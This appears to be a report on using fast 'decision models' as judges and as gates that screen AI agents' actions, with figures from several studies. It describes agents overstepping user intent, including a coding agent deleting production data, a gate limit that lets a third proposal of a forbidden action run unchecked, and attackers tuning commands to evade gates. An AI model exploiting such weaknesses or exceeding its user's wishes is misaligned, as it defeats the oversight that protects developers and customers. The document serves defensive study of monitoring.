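Some checks are much harder for a judge than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and Decider with three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on grading responses against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Each judge graded the same 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, drawn from seven public benchmarks with human judgments. Two of the nine test sets had only yes/no criteria, and the other seven mostly asked for a grade on a scale.

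For six of the nine sets, the table shows how often each judge gave exactly the same answer as people did. The last column shows how often a single human rater matched the other raters' average.

| Material | Jev | Decider | Best of the three LLMs | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers, yes/no | 81.0% | 80.3% | 79.2% | – |
| Health chatbot replies, yes/no | 77.1% | 75.4% | 79.6% | – |
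| Replies in conversations about a topic, graded | 62.0% | 60.6% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| Whole dialogues, graded | 48.6% | 41.1% | 56.9% | 64.9% |
| AI assistants' replies, graded | 48.6% | 63.1% | 54.6% | – |
| Language learners' essays, graded | 13.4% | 47.1% | 29.8% | 51.4% |

On the yes/no criteria, Jev was significantly better than an LLM judge in three of six comparisons and significantly worse in none. The four comparisons in which it was significantly worse all used graded scales. Grading everything with Jev cost 6.3 cents, while the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much.

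A model can agree poorly with human raters on a graded scale because its grades are consistently higher or lower than theirs. Human raters gave 36% of their essay grades at the two highest levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three LLM judges. A correction fitted on human grades could remove much of such a shift, though Rao and Callison-Burch did not fit one. The type of question also affects accuracy. Jev's accuracy on single turns of dialogue rose from 56.2% to 66.7% when they asked it for a score instead of a choice among the same levels.

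A program that always gave the assistants' replies the same grade would have been right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the LLM judges. Decider did better, but its training data included labels from this benchmark. Before relying on a judge for a graded check, a team should compare its accuracy with that of always giving the same grade.

Jev also falls further behind a strong LLM on harder material. Tang and Zheng review a study in which Li and colleagues had Jev and GPT-6 Astra pick the better of two responses. Jev trailed by 1.3 points on the benchmark RewardBench, by 14.6 on JudgeBench, and by 19.8 on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. Its confidence also became much less informative on examples that were adversarial or had no reference answer, so a confidence threshold would help least where Jev makes the most mistakes.

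### Judges that make the same mistakes

As with routing, a cascade that passes doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge improves accuracy only if that judge corrects the first one's mistakes. Decision models answer without writing out their reasoning, while LLM judges usually reason first, so the two might fail on different responses.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested three LLM judges on Jev's confident errors. From each of the seven graded sets, they took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev had the most confidence, 84 in total. The judges gave 252 verdicts, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

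The judges would repeat some errors even if they erred independently, for example because they all tend to grade too strictly. To estimate how often this would happen, the researchers counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other responses with the same criterion and human grade. This predicted a repetition rate of 50.3%, about half the observed rate. The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of Decider's confident errors, compared with a predicted 47.9%. Using a more expensive model from each LLM vendor hardly helped with Jev's errors, since those models still repeated 94.8% of them.

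The human grades may explain some of the errors. In the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, and in some of them the judges may have sided with a reasonable minority. But the LLM judges also repeated Jev's errors on cases where all the raters agreed, and rater disagreement can't explain those.

Rao and Callison-Burch list several other possible causes that their data can't separate. All the judges may read the criteria too literally, avoid the highest grades, or lack conventions that the human raters knew. The judges may also have learned the same habits from similar training data. Decider has a direct link to Luna, since its developers' training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, to label synthetic examples.

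Because the judges share these errors, a cascade can gain little. On graded scales, Jev's confidence only weakly separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the sets and 0.49, no better than chance, on the essays. The cascade never sends Jev's confident errors to the second judge, which would fail to correct most of them anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed cascades that started with Jev, choosing the threshold on half of the responses and testing it on the other half. The best one beat the most accurate single judge by 1.5 points, but on six of the nine sets the cascade did worse than that judge. Combining the judges' verdicts in a jury produced no significant improvement either.

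On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost. In the study by Li and colleagues, a cascade scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 93.1.

The same finding makes agreement between judges weaker evidence that a response is good. Suppose the first judge misses 22 of 100 failing responses, as Microsoft's did at 0.75. A second judge with the same miss rate and independent errors would miss about 5 of those 22. If the second judge instead repeated 96% of the first judge's misses, as the LLM judges did with Jev's most confident errors, about 21 failing responses would pass both.

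To find failures that both judges miss, a team needs people to read some of the responses that passed. In the example with 1,000 responses, 652 pass at a threshold of 0.75, and 22 of those are failures. A random sample of 100 passed responses would contain about three of those failures.

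## Gating an agent's actions before they run

A gate checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. The program holds the action, sends a decision model one or more questions about it, and runs it only if the answers pass. A gate can therefore stop an agent from deleting the wrong database, while a judge that grades finished work can only record the mistake after the data is gone. The agent waits during each check, and a coding agent may propose hundreds of actions in a session, so a gate has to be fast and cheap to run as well as accurate.

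### From "is this dangerous?" to separate properties

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 decision models from 15 vendors, along with two ordinary LLMs, as gates for coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product checks agents' actions against a user's rules. The study cites an incident in which a coding agent destroyed a company's production data and every backup in nine seconds.

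Beno's project began with broad judgments, such as whether an action is dangerous. In its second round of tests, it replaced them with rules about single properties of an action, like "This action permanently deletes files" or "This action reads passwords or keys."

A single probability that a command is dangerous combines what the command does with how much a particular user minds, so no label could be right for all users. For example, `rm -rf node_modules` deletes a folder of program libraries that a developer can download again in a minute. Some developers consider this routine, while others want to approve every deletion. Whether a command permanently deletes files is a question of fact, and each user can choose to allow such commands, block them or be asked first.

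Ordinary code, called a policy engine, combines the answers. A simple version could look like this:

```
if request_failed:
    ask_user()
else:
    matched = [r for r in rules if probability[r] >= 0.5]
    if any(r.decision == "block" for r in matched):
        block()
    elif any(r.decision == "ask" for r in matched):
        ask_user()
    else:
        run()
```

A rule that restricts actions must match if any part of an action has the restricted property, so a harmless command followed by a deletion counts as a deletion. A rule that permits actions, such as one for commands that only read files, must match only if every part of the action qualifies. Otherwise an agent could get a deletion approved by attaching it to a permitted command.

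The paper measures the effect of spelling out what each rule does and doesn't cover, which was the next step away from broad judgments. It doesn't measure the gain from the initial switch alone, because it reports results only from the project's fourth round.

### One command and 27 questions

In one of the study's invented cases, an agent working on a bookkeeping program uses git, a tool that stores successive versions of source code, and proposes three commands in a row. The first lists what changed in the latest version. The second, `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, removes that version and discards any edits the developer has not yet saved in git. The third shows the result.

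The policy engine puts the commands, working folder, type of computer and agent's name into the state. It adds 27 yes/no questions, one per rule. This case matches the rule on discarding unsaved changes, whose recommended setting is "block".

In the basic version of the test, each question contained only the rule's name and a one-sentence definition. A fuller version added examples and counterexamples. For this rule, a hard reset counts even within a longer chain of commands. A soft reset doesn't count, because it keeps the developer's edits, and neither does a dry run, which only lists what a command would delete. The fuller text of the rule on permanent deletion excludes hard resets, since another rule covers them.

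Shared instructions tell the model to treat the action as untrusted data and never to follow commands inside it. They also state that a user's permission doesn't change what an action is. A deletion the user requested is still a deletion, and the policy engine decides what to do about it.

The product originally repeated these instructions in every question, and in this case the repetitions made up about three quarters of the request. Sending them once with the state shortened the request and had no consistent effect on detection.

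### How Beno built the test

Real users' commands are private, so Beno used 2,643 invented actions from 106 development scenarios. Some have a hazardous property, and others only resemble actions that do, for example by quoting a deletion command in a note. Some contain text that tries to give the model instructions, and some can't be judged without more information.

GPT-6 wrote the actions and labelled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled them under a written rulebook without seeing the first labels, and the two models agreed on 99.9% of the labels. Before running any model, Beno set aside 1,108 actions from 44 scenarios for the final test. The main results cover the 23 restricting rules that a model can judge from the action alone.

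The high agreement shows that the rulebook is clear, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that both LLMs share. The same two LLMs also wrote the examples and counterexamples, without seeing the cases, the labels or each other's text. An LLM might still interpret a rule's scope the same way when writing examples as when labeling.

### Detection and needless interruptions

Two figures describe how well a gate works here. Detection is the share of hazardous properties that the model flags, and one action can have several. The needless interruption rate is the share of clean actions, those that match none of the 23 restricting rules, on which at least one of these rules fires. The table shows both figures with definitions alone and with the examples that Opus wrote, at a threshold of 0.5:

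| Model | Hazards detected | Clean actions interrupted | Median time | Cost per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% → 98.2% | 30.6% → 4.8% | 0.12 s | $0.46 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% → 98.6% | 11.5% → 6.3% | 2.35 s | $0.22 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 87.0% → 98.5% | 21.8% → 11.5% | 0.19 s | $1.40 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 77.0% → 97.5% | 24.2% → 15.5% | 0.66 s | $0.44 |
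| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an LLM | 69.5% → 92.5% | 11.9% → 16.3% | 1.39 s | $2.03 |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% → 80.1% | 12.3% → 11.1% | 2.57 s | $1.11 |

The examples improved detection for all 23 models that were still available, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. They usually reduced false alarms too. In a session with 200 clean actions, Jev would interrupt the developer about 61 times with definitions alone and about 10 times with examples.

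The high interruption rates are surprising at first, because each rule is rarely wrong. With definitions alone, Jev wrongly flagged only 2.49% of the properties that were absent. But the gate applies 23 rules to every action, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the developer. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

```
1 − (1 − 0.0249)^23 ≈ 0.44
```

The actual rate was lower, at 30.6%. Several false alarms can fall on the same action, and some fall on actions that another rule correctly flags, where they cause no extra interruption, so the error rate per rule is a poor guide to how often a gate will interrupt people unnecessarily. With examples, Liquid AI's d1-ultra wrongly flagged 0.23% of absent properties, compared with 0.83% for Jev, but it interrupted slightly more clean actions (6.0% against 4.8%). Beno therefore advises developers to measure interruptions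 per action.

Microsoft-Decision-1 gained 20.5 points in detection from the examples, one of the larger improvements, and ranked eighth of 23. Its weakness was false alarms. It interrupted 39 of the 252 clean actions, the most among the ten models with the best detection, while Jev interrupted 12. At those rates, the session with 200 clean actions would have about 31 interruptions with Microsoft-Decision-1 and 10 with Jev. Microsoft-Decision-1 let about 7 of the 768 hazardous actions (0.9%) through without any correct flag, compared with about 10 (1.3%) for Jev, a difference too small to favor either model. The study used the October version, so it doesn't show whether version 1.1 raises fewer false alarms.

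Both LLMs in the study did worse than the leading decision models. This was not a matched comparison, because the LLMs were small, cheap models that wrote their probabilities as text.

### What the examples add

Examples could help by giving the model command names to look for. To test this, Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and files in the examples with general descriptions. Detection by the ten strongest models changed by at most half a point, so they must already be able to recognize what the commands do. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. Three strong models also did about as well when the same boundaries were written as ordinary paragraphs. These models lacked information about which actions the user allows.

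Part of the improvement comes from how the study defines a correct answer. Its labels follow the fuller boundaries, which the definitions alone don't state. For example, excluding the deletion of a temporary folder as trivial is a reasonable reading of the short definition but counts as an error in the study. This hardly matters for a product, since users want the gate to apply their boundaries, but the gain doesn't mean that the models became better at recognizing dangerous actions.

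The result also held on 16 scenarios written after the first experiments, where 22 of the 23 models detected more hazards with examples than without. Examples raised Jev's detection rate from 84.6% to 95.6% and reduced its interruptions from 15 to 4 of 60 clean actions. Even with examples, Jev missed 4.4% of the hazards in these scenarios, compared with 1.8% in the main test. A gate will probably do somewhat worse on work unlike the cases used to design it.

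It is unclear how often a gate would interrupt real work. Beno designed some of the clean actions to resemble hazards, so typical work might cause fewer false alarms. But the study counts an interruption as correct whenever a rule really matches. A developer who asked the agent to delete a temporary folder and then has to approve the deletion would probably consider that interruption needless too.

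By the cost rule, the threshold of 0.5 is right only if a needless interruption costs as much as a missed hazard. If an interruption costs 2 dollars of a developer's time and an unwanted deletion costs 200, the gate should ask whenever the probability of such a deletion is above 2/200, or 0.01. Beno did not test other thresholds or the calibration of the probabilities. A much lower threshold on 23 rules could bring back many of the interruptions that the examples removed.

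For some hazards, the study has too few labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The main test contains only 16 cases of writing to a production database, and a model that flagged all 16 could still miss up to about 17% of such cases in use.

### Speed, cost and missing text

Before the test, Beno decided that a usable product must answer within three seconds and cost at most 50 cents per thousand actions. When given examples, 19 of the 23 models answered at least 95% of requests within three seconds, nine met the cost limit, and eight, including Microsoft-Decision-1, met both. Over a session of 200 actions, Jev would add 24 seconds of waiting and Microsoft's model would add a little over two minutes. Each would cost about 9 cents.

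Most of the cost comes from the rules. Jev cost 46 cents per thousand actions, which at its price corresponds to about 11,000 tokens per request, and most of the actions in the test are shorter than a thousand characters. GLiDE, which charges for the whole input again with every question, cost $5.24 per thousand actions, more than ten times as much as Jev, for about the same accuracy.

A gate can also fail because it receives only part of an action. Even a better model can't flag a deletion in text it doesn't receive. Beno cut long actions to their first 16 kilobytes, as a program might do to stay within a model's input limit. Detection fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of the 21 models. Ten models that had found every hazard in the complete actions found only 65.2% after the cut. The test used only 20 actions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Agent Approve chose Jev as its main model but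 sends very long actions to SubQ Snap, another decision model.

The study included actions that contain instructions to the model, but it did not test an attacker who keeps revising an action until it passes. Beno cites research by Xu and colleagues in which carefully chosen, ordinary-looking background details turned a decision model's correct answers into errors. An agent under an attacker's influence could add such details to its commands. Beno also cites Liu, who found that a decision model can have good overall accuracy and still miss some categories of attack with high confidence.

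### A gate that returns the action for revision

A customer-service agent's action can be wrong because of something the customer wrote several messages earlier, so its gate has to read the conversation as well as the action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a gate that reads both and, when it finds a problem, returns the action to the agent with feedback. Its decision model is Kev-27B, a larger relative of the open model Kev-9B from the routing tests.

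Preparation happens before any customer arrives. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy and writes three things for each tool that changes the company's records:

- Yes/no questions about the policy, the customer's wishes and the steps the agent has to complete first.
- A logical rule that combines the answers, since the policy may accept any one of several conditions.
- A short program that checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, because decision models are poor at arithmetic.

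For an airline's six tools, this produced 86 questions. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline itself cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. A simplified form of the rule for cancellations is:

```
allowed = booking_belongs_to_customer
          and no_flight_already_taken
          and at_least_one_of_the_four_conditions
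          and customer_asked_to_cancel
          and customer_confirmed_the_details
```

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy ticket booked 13 days ago without insurance, and the flight is still running. The agent proposes to call the cancellation tool straight away. The call would change a record, so JevAct holds it and runs the check. The program finds that 312 hours have passed since the booking and that none of the four conditions applies. Kev reads the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and might return these probabilities:

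| Question | Probability of yes | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer ask to cancel? | 0.98 | yes |
| Does at least one condition apply? | 0.20 | yes |
| Did the customer confirm the details? | 0.03 | no |

An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of yes is 0.05 or lower. Kev's probability that any condition applies is 0.20, which is low, but not low enough to stop the call on its own. The program still catches the problem because the records settle whether a condition applies. The missing confirmation also makes the rule false.

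JevAct discards the proposed call and returns the list of failed checks to the agent. The agent can correct the call, ask the customer for missing information or explain that it can't cancel the ticket. An explanation goes straight to the customer because it changes no record. If the agent proposes the same call again, JevAct flags it again and directs the agent to reply to the customer instead.

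JevAct allows the agent only two revisions, and a third proposal runs without a check. This limit keeps the agent from getting stuck when the gate is wrong, but it also lets the agent carry out a forbidden cancellation by proposing it three times. For irreversible actions, a developer could change the last step so that the program calls a person instead of running the third proposal.

### Giving up too early

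On technical support tasks, JevAct runs a second check before the agent transfers the customer to a person or tells the customer that nothing more can be done. Opus turns the policy into a list of troubleshooting steps for each type of problem. Kev estimates which problem the customer has and whether the conversation has settled each step. If a required step is still open, the agent receives that step as feedback and gets one chance to revise its action.

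The wording of these questions matters. Mobile data may fail because a customer is abroad with roaming switched off. Under an early version of the question, the roaming step counted as settled if the customer was not travelling. Nobody had mentioned travel, so the step looked settled even though the agent had never asked. The researchers therefore added an instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out if nobody had discussed it.

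### Gains on Telecom and BFCL

The researchers compared JevAct with an ordinary agent program that runs every proposed call at once, using the same LLM as the agent in both. In two of the tests, called Airline and Telecom, another LLM plays the customer. The third, BFCL, has fixed user messages and no company policy, so JevAct used general checks there, such as whether the user requested a change or an error message made it necessary. Each agent attempted every task three times. The table shows the average change with JevAct, in percentage points:

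| Test | Agents | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Agents that improved on all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 8 | +16.0 | +16.9 | 8 of 8 |
| Airline, 50 tasks | 6 | +5.0 | +3.0 | 4 of 6 |
| BFCL, 800 tasks | 9 | +0.5 | +3.2 | 9 of 9 |

On Telecom, the gate raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all three times from 39.5% to 80.7%. With the gate, GPT-4.1 solved 83.3% of the tasks at least once, up from 45.6%, but only 17.5% all three times, up from 11.4%. The gate thus helped GPT-4.1 solve many more tasks at least once, but didn't make it reliable.

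On BFCL, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 0.1 to 9.6 points. The share solved in at least one attempt fell slightly for five of the nine agents. The gate seems to have made agents more consistent on tasks they could already solve, but it did little to help them solve new ones.

The Telecom result depends on which model plays the customer. When the open LLM gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1, which played the customer in the main test, the share of tasks solved all three times changed by −1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.4. Even the upper end is below 6.1 points, the smallest gain any agent made in the main test. Telecom agents have to guide the customer through steps on the customer's own phone, so a simulated customer who follows instructions differently could change how often an agent gives up early, or how much another suggestion helps. Real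 customers also differ, so a phone company can't assume it would get the main test's 17-point gain.

### How much of the gain comes from the decision model

JevAct combines program checks, Kev's answers and an extra chance for the agent to think again. *Think Before You Act* separates these parts in a test on Airline with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt per task:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
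| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every record-changing call returned once, whether right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Program checks only | 68.0% |
| Program checks and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

The program checks alone produce most of the improvement. The last two rows differ by only two tasks out of 50, so this test can't show whether Kev adds anything to the checks. For companies whose policies depend on dates, amounts and ticket types, ordinary code may be the most valuable part of a gate.

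Returning every call once didn't help GPT-4.1, so that agent needed to know what was wrong. But for gpt-oss-120b, returning every call once raised the share of Airline tasks it solved all three times from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. Returning calls at random, as often as the gate does, had the same effect. This agent only needed to reconsider its calls, whether or not the gate had found a real problem.

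The Telecom feedback also contained many wrong suggestions. The researchers reconstructed 609 moments when an agent was about to give up. In these, Kev's feedback named 319 of the 533 fixes that the tasks still required, but also 193 that they didn't. Such a false alarm does little harm, since it adds only one step for the agent and the customer. The same error rate would be much worse for a gate that blocks payments.

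An LLM can fill Kev's role, but it costs more. With GPT-4.1 as the Airline agent, the agent's success rate was between 67% and 72% with each of four LLM judges, and in the same range with Kev. The estimated cost per task was less than 0.2 cents for Kev and about 2 cents for GPT-4.1 as the judge.

The judge's fee can be a small part of the total cost. On Telecom, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, conversations were longer with JevAct, so the agent processed 28% more text, or about 37,000 extra tokens per task. This adds about 7 cents per task at GPT-4.1's list price. The extra cost is worthwhile if the longer conversation solves the customer's problem, but a comparison of judges' fees leaves it out.

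### Incorrect calls that broke no rule

To examine the gate's misses, the researchers collected 260 calls that agents proposed in Airline tasks, of which 101 were incorrect. Of the incorrect calls, 42 failed none of the compiled questions. *Think Before You Act* explains that these calls were wrong because they didn't match the customer's request, while the questions express the company's policy.

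A customer might ask for the cheapest flight that arrives before noon, and the agent might pick a permitted flight that arrives at eleven but costs 80 dollars more than another flight that arrives before noon. The agent summarizes the booking, and the customer agrees without knowing about the cheaper flight. Every policy check passes because the flight exists, the payment method is valid and the customer confirmed the details. To catch the error, the gate would need a question about what this customer asked for, which someone would have to write after the conversation began.

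Opus had instructions to write questions about the customer's intentions, including whether each detail of a call matches what the customer wanted. But it wrote them before any conversation, so they had to apply to every customer. In the example, the answer to a general question such as "Did the customer choose this flight?" is yes.

The judge may miss a call that fails one of its questions. The main test used a strict threshold of 0.05, which kept false alarms rare but let many incorrect calls through. Kev flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones. On inputs longer than 8,192 tokens, Kev-27B caught 11 of 32 incorrect calls, while Kev-9B caught 2. Changing the threshold didn't improve Kev-9B's result, so a developer who saves money with a smaller judge may lose most of the protection in long conversations.

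JevAct's preparation can also remove useful questions. It drops any question that signals a confident violation in more than 10% of logged calls, on the assumption that real violations are rarer than that. This filter needs no labels, and it removed 17 of the 86 Airline questions. But if an agent often breaks one rule, the filter could drop the question that would detect those violations.

The coding study has the same limit built into its design. Beno counts an action as clean if none of the 23 restricting rules applies, so an action can be clean even if it edits the wrong file or fixes a different bug from the one the developer described. In the main test, the models didn't see the developer's request. Beno leaves open how much that request, or trusted facts about the project, would help.

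Both gates can therefore catch a breach of a written rule if the request contains the necessary evidence. A low rate of missed hazards covers only breaches of those rules. To measure how often an agent departs from what its user wanted, a developer has to compare finished tasks with users' requests, as in the Airline labels.

### Shell commands at Datadog

Few companies have described how such gates work in practice. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, AJ Stuyvenberg, an engineer at the monitoring software company Datadog, reports that the API helps Datadog score the risk of shell commands that agents write. A shell command can change or delete almost anything the agent's account can reach.

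This is a customer's statement in a vendor's product announcement, so it is good evidence that a company uses a decision model for this purpose but weak evidence that the model is accurate. Beno's test gives a better idea of the same product's errors. With examples, the product detected 98.5% of the hazards and interrupted 11.5% of the clean actions. The test used invented commands and Beno's rules, so Datadog's figures could be quite different.

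A single overall risk score depends on how the model weighs different harms, such as a deleted log and a leaked password. If the program instead asks about each property of an action separately, the company can set those weights itself and change them without changing the model.

### Scores that steer experiments in Microsoft Discovery

In Microsoft Discovery, a platform for scientific research, a score helps determine how an agent revises its plan after an experiment. Pogorelec reports that in Microsoft's own test, Microsoft-Decision-1 scored results three times as fast as an LLM, and the whole replanning process ran nearly four times as fast. Microsoft also called these scores 46 times more consistent.

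Faster scoring can't explain the whole gain. Even if scoring had taken up all the time, tripling its speed would have made the process at most three times as fast. More consistent scores may also have led the agents to revise their plans less often, or Microsoft may have changed other steps along with the model. The published figures don't separate these possibilities.

Consistent scores keep an agent from switching plans because of random variation. Suppose two plans deserve scores of 70 and 72, but an LLM's scores vary by 5 points between runs. An agent that always follows the higher score would often switch plans because of this variation alone. Microsoft reported no figures on whether the scores were accurate or whether the agents reached better scientific results.

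Errors are also harder to notice when a gate screens experiments than when it screens commands. A developer interrupted over a harmless command can see the mistake and report it. When a low score leads an agent to drop a promising experiment, nobody learns what the experiment would have shown. A laboratory could estimate how often this happens by running a small random sample of the experiments its agents rejected.

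## What reliance on scorers changes for human oversight

When a score determines which steps run and which cases a person sees, people oversee an agent mainly through thresholds, rules and samples. What they can still see and change depends on what the score controls:

| Use | What reaches a person | What an overseer can change | Errors that stay out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Requests below the threshold | Threshold, destinations and their descriptions | Requests that go to the wrong team with high confidence |
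| Classifying text | Totals, and flags below the review threshold | Definitions, corrections to the probabilities | Events the model didn't flag |
| Prioritizing | The top of the list | Cost of each level, alarm threshold | Urgent items near the bottom |
| Verifying output | Responses that fail | Criteria, threshold | Bad responses that pass |
| Gating actions | Actions that match an "ask" rule | Rules and what each one triggers | Harmful actions that match no rule |

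Some of these errors get noticed without anyone looking for them. A technical team that receives a billing complaint will send it back, and an incident ranked too low may get worse until somebody calls. But if a crash narrative mentions a faulty brake and the model doesn't flag it, nothing later in the process reveals the mistake, so overseers have to search hardest for errors of this kind.

### Checks on every step

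The best argument for scorers is that they make it affordable to check every decision. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 small decisions a day. If a person takes two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 3,333 hours, so most would go unchecked. If each decision takes 1,000 tokens, Jev scores all of them for $4.20.

A threshold is also explicit, whereas two experienced reviewers may apply different standards without knowing it, and one reviewer's standard may slip during a long afternoon. A team that wants to raise a threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 can first apply the new value to last month's stored scores to see how many more cases people would have to review and, where the team has labels, how many errors the change would have stopped.

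People then spend their time where errors are common. In Islam's test on bank messages, Jev was wrong on one in forty answers at a confidence of 1.0, but on more than half of its answers at a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

### People who approve by habit

One alternative to a scorer is to ask a person before every risky step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. The 97% rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. In addition, 62% of users had used a mode that skips the prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

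To measure how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%). The classifier Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

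Anthropic sells the product and doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with their own data at risk may be more careful. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end. Fewer prompts might therefore help, but even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

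Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a language model first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. Like a decision model, it answers a yes/no question, but it gives no probability. The model reasons in writing and decides again only if its first answer says to block.

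| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One-word filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Written reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more unwanted actions through. The right-hand column comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the final miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Gates with rules written in advance have a similar weakness, because the rules don't account for what a particular user wants.

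When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Results from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks could explain some of the gap.

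### What a score leaves out

A decision model gives no reasons for its answers, which makes the remaining human reviews harder. Asking about each property separately, as Beno's coding gate does, helps reviewers narrow down where the fault is but doesn't explain the model's answer.

A more serious objection is that no person reviews confident errors. If a bank acted only on answers Jev scored at 1.0, about 10 wrong decisions per 1,000 messages would still go through unreviewed. A second model is a poor substitute for human review, since LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident grading errors.

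The threshold can also become a policy that nobody has examined. The 0.90 in the help-desk code implies that a misrouted ticket costs ten times as much as a review, but the programmer may have set it without asking anyone about costs. The right threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a review costs 2 dollars, and a wrongly refused refund costs the company 20 dollars in complaints and the customer 80 dollars. The company's own costs give a threshold of 0.90, but adding the customer's loss raises it to 0.98. Managers would probably debate a written rule about refusing refunds without human review, yet they may never see the number in the code that has the same effect. A company can reduce this risk by recording, next to each threshold, the costs behind it, the person responsible and the date of the last test.

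Anthropic's experiment weakens the case for asking people to review every decision, but it doesn't show that scores can replace human review. Whether they can depends on what happens to cases with uncertain scores and on whether anyone checks the cases with confident ones.

### Where the doubtful cases go

Tang and Zheng recorded where low-confidence cases go in the 28 papers they audited. Their entries give these totals:

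| Destination of doubtful cases | Papers |
|---|---|
| Not reported | 14 |
| A stronger model, when confidence is low | 5 |
| Another model, but on a schedule, for a fixed sample or after a particular answer | 3 |
| A person | 2 |
| Not applicable | 4 |

Half of the papers, and 14 of the 24 to which the question applies, don't report where doubtful cases go. Ten of the 14 use a decision model to replace one step in a larger program, such as reading a request or rating a video. Tang and Zheng argue that if doubtful cases go nowhere, the fair comparison is with a conventional classifier, because the program doesn't use the probability.

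Only two papers describe sending doubtful cases to people. One tests software that looks for security weaknesses and marks some findings for human review, but the evaluation never used that step. The other, Rafe and Das's study of crash narratives, calculates how many flagged cases people would have to read. Neither tests how well reviewers decide the cases they receive, although the argument for escalation depends on it.

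The audit found little early evidence about human review of these models' doubtful answers. It covers research from the first days after Jev's release, so it doesn't show what companies do.

### One hundred hours of review

A company can calculate its review workload before it chooses a threshold. If its agents make 100,000 decisions a day, the program escalates 3% of them and each review takes two minutes, then

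```
100,000 × 0.03 × 2 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a day
```

If each reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the company needs 17 reviewers. At $2 per review, the day's reviews cost $6,000, compared with $4.20 for the model. Each extra percentage point of escalation adds 33 hours of review a day. If the company doesn't hire more reviewers when the queue doubles, each case gets one minute instead of two, and reviewers may start to approve cases by habit.

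Two minutes may also be too short, because the cases that a model finds doubtful are often hard for people too. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, examines this problem for governance reviews, the checks of security, contracts and costs that a company carries out before it buys or builds software. The human work left after automation is

```
hours = cases × [q × e + (1 − q) × r + w] + upkeep
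```

where q is the share of cases that people handle as exceptions, e is the time for each exception, r is the time people still spend on each routine case, and w is the average time for corrections. Sampled audits count toward r, and maintaining the rules and connections counts toward upkeep.

A company that automates 80% of its cases might save less than 40% of the work. If the remaining 20% are exceptions that originally took twice as long as the average case, they accounted for 40% of the hours. If automation then makes each exception take 50% longer, for instance because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the software did, the exceptions alone use 60% of the original hours.

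Canale also works through an invented example in which 140 full-time employees do the reviews and software later handles about 77% of the cases. Depending on the assumptions, the company then needs 44, 85, 89 or 169 employees. The highest figure assumes that exceptions take longer than before, that people still check routine cases at length, and that corrections and upkeep add more work. A company therefore can't use the share of cases decided automatically to work out how much human work remains.

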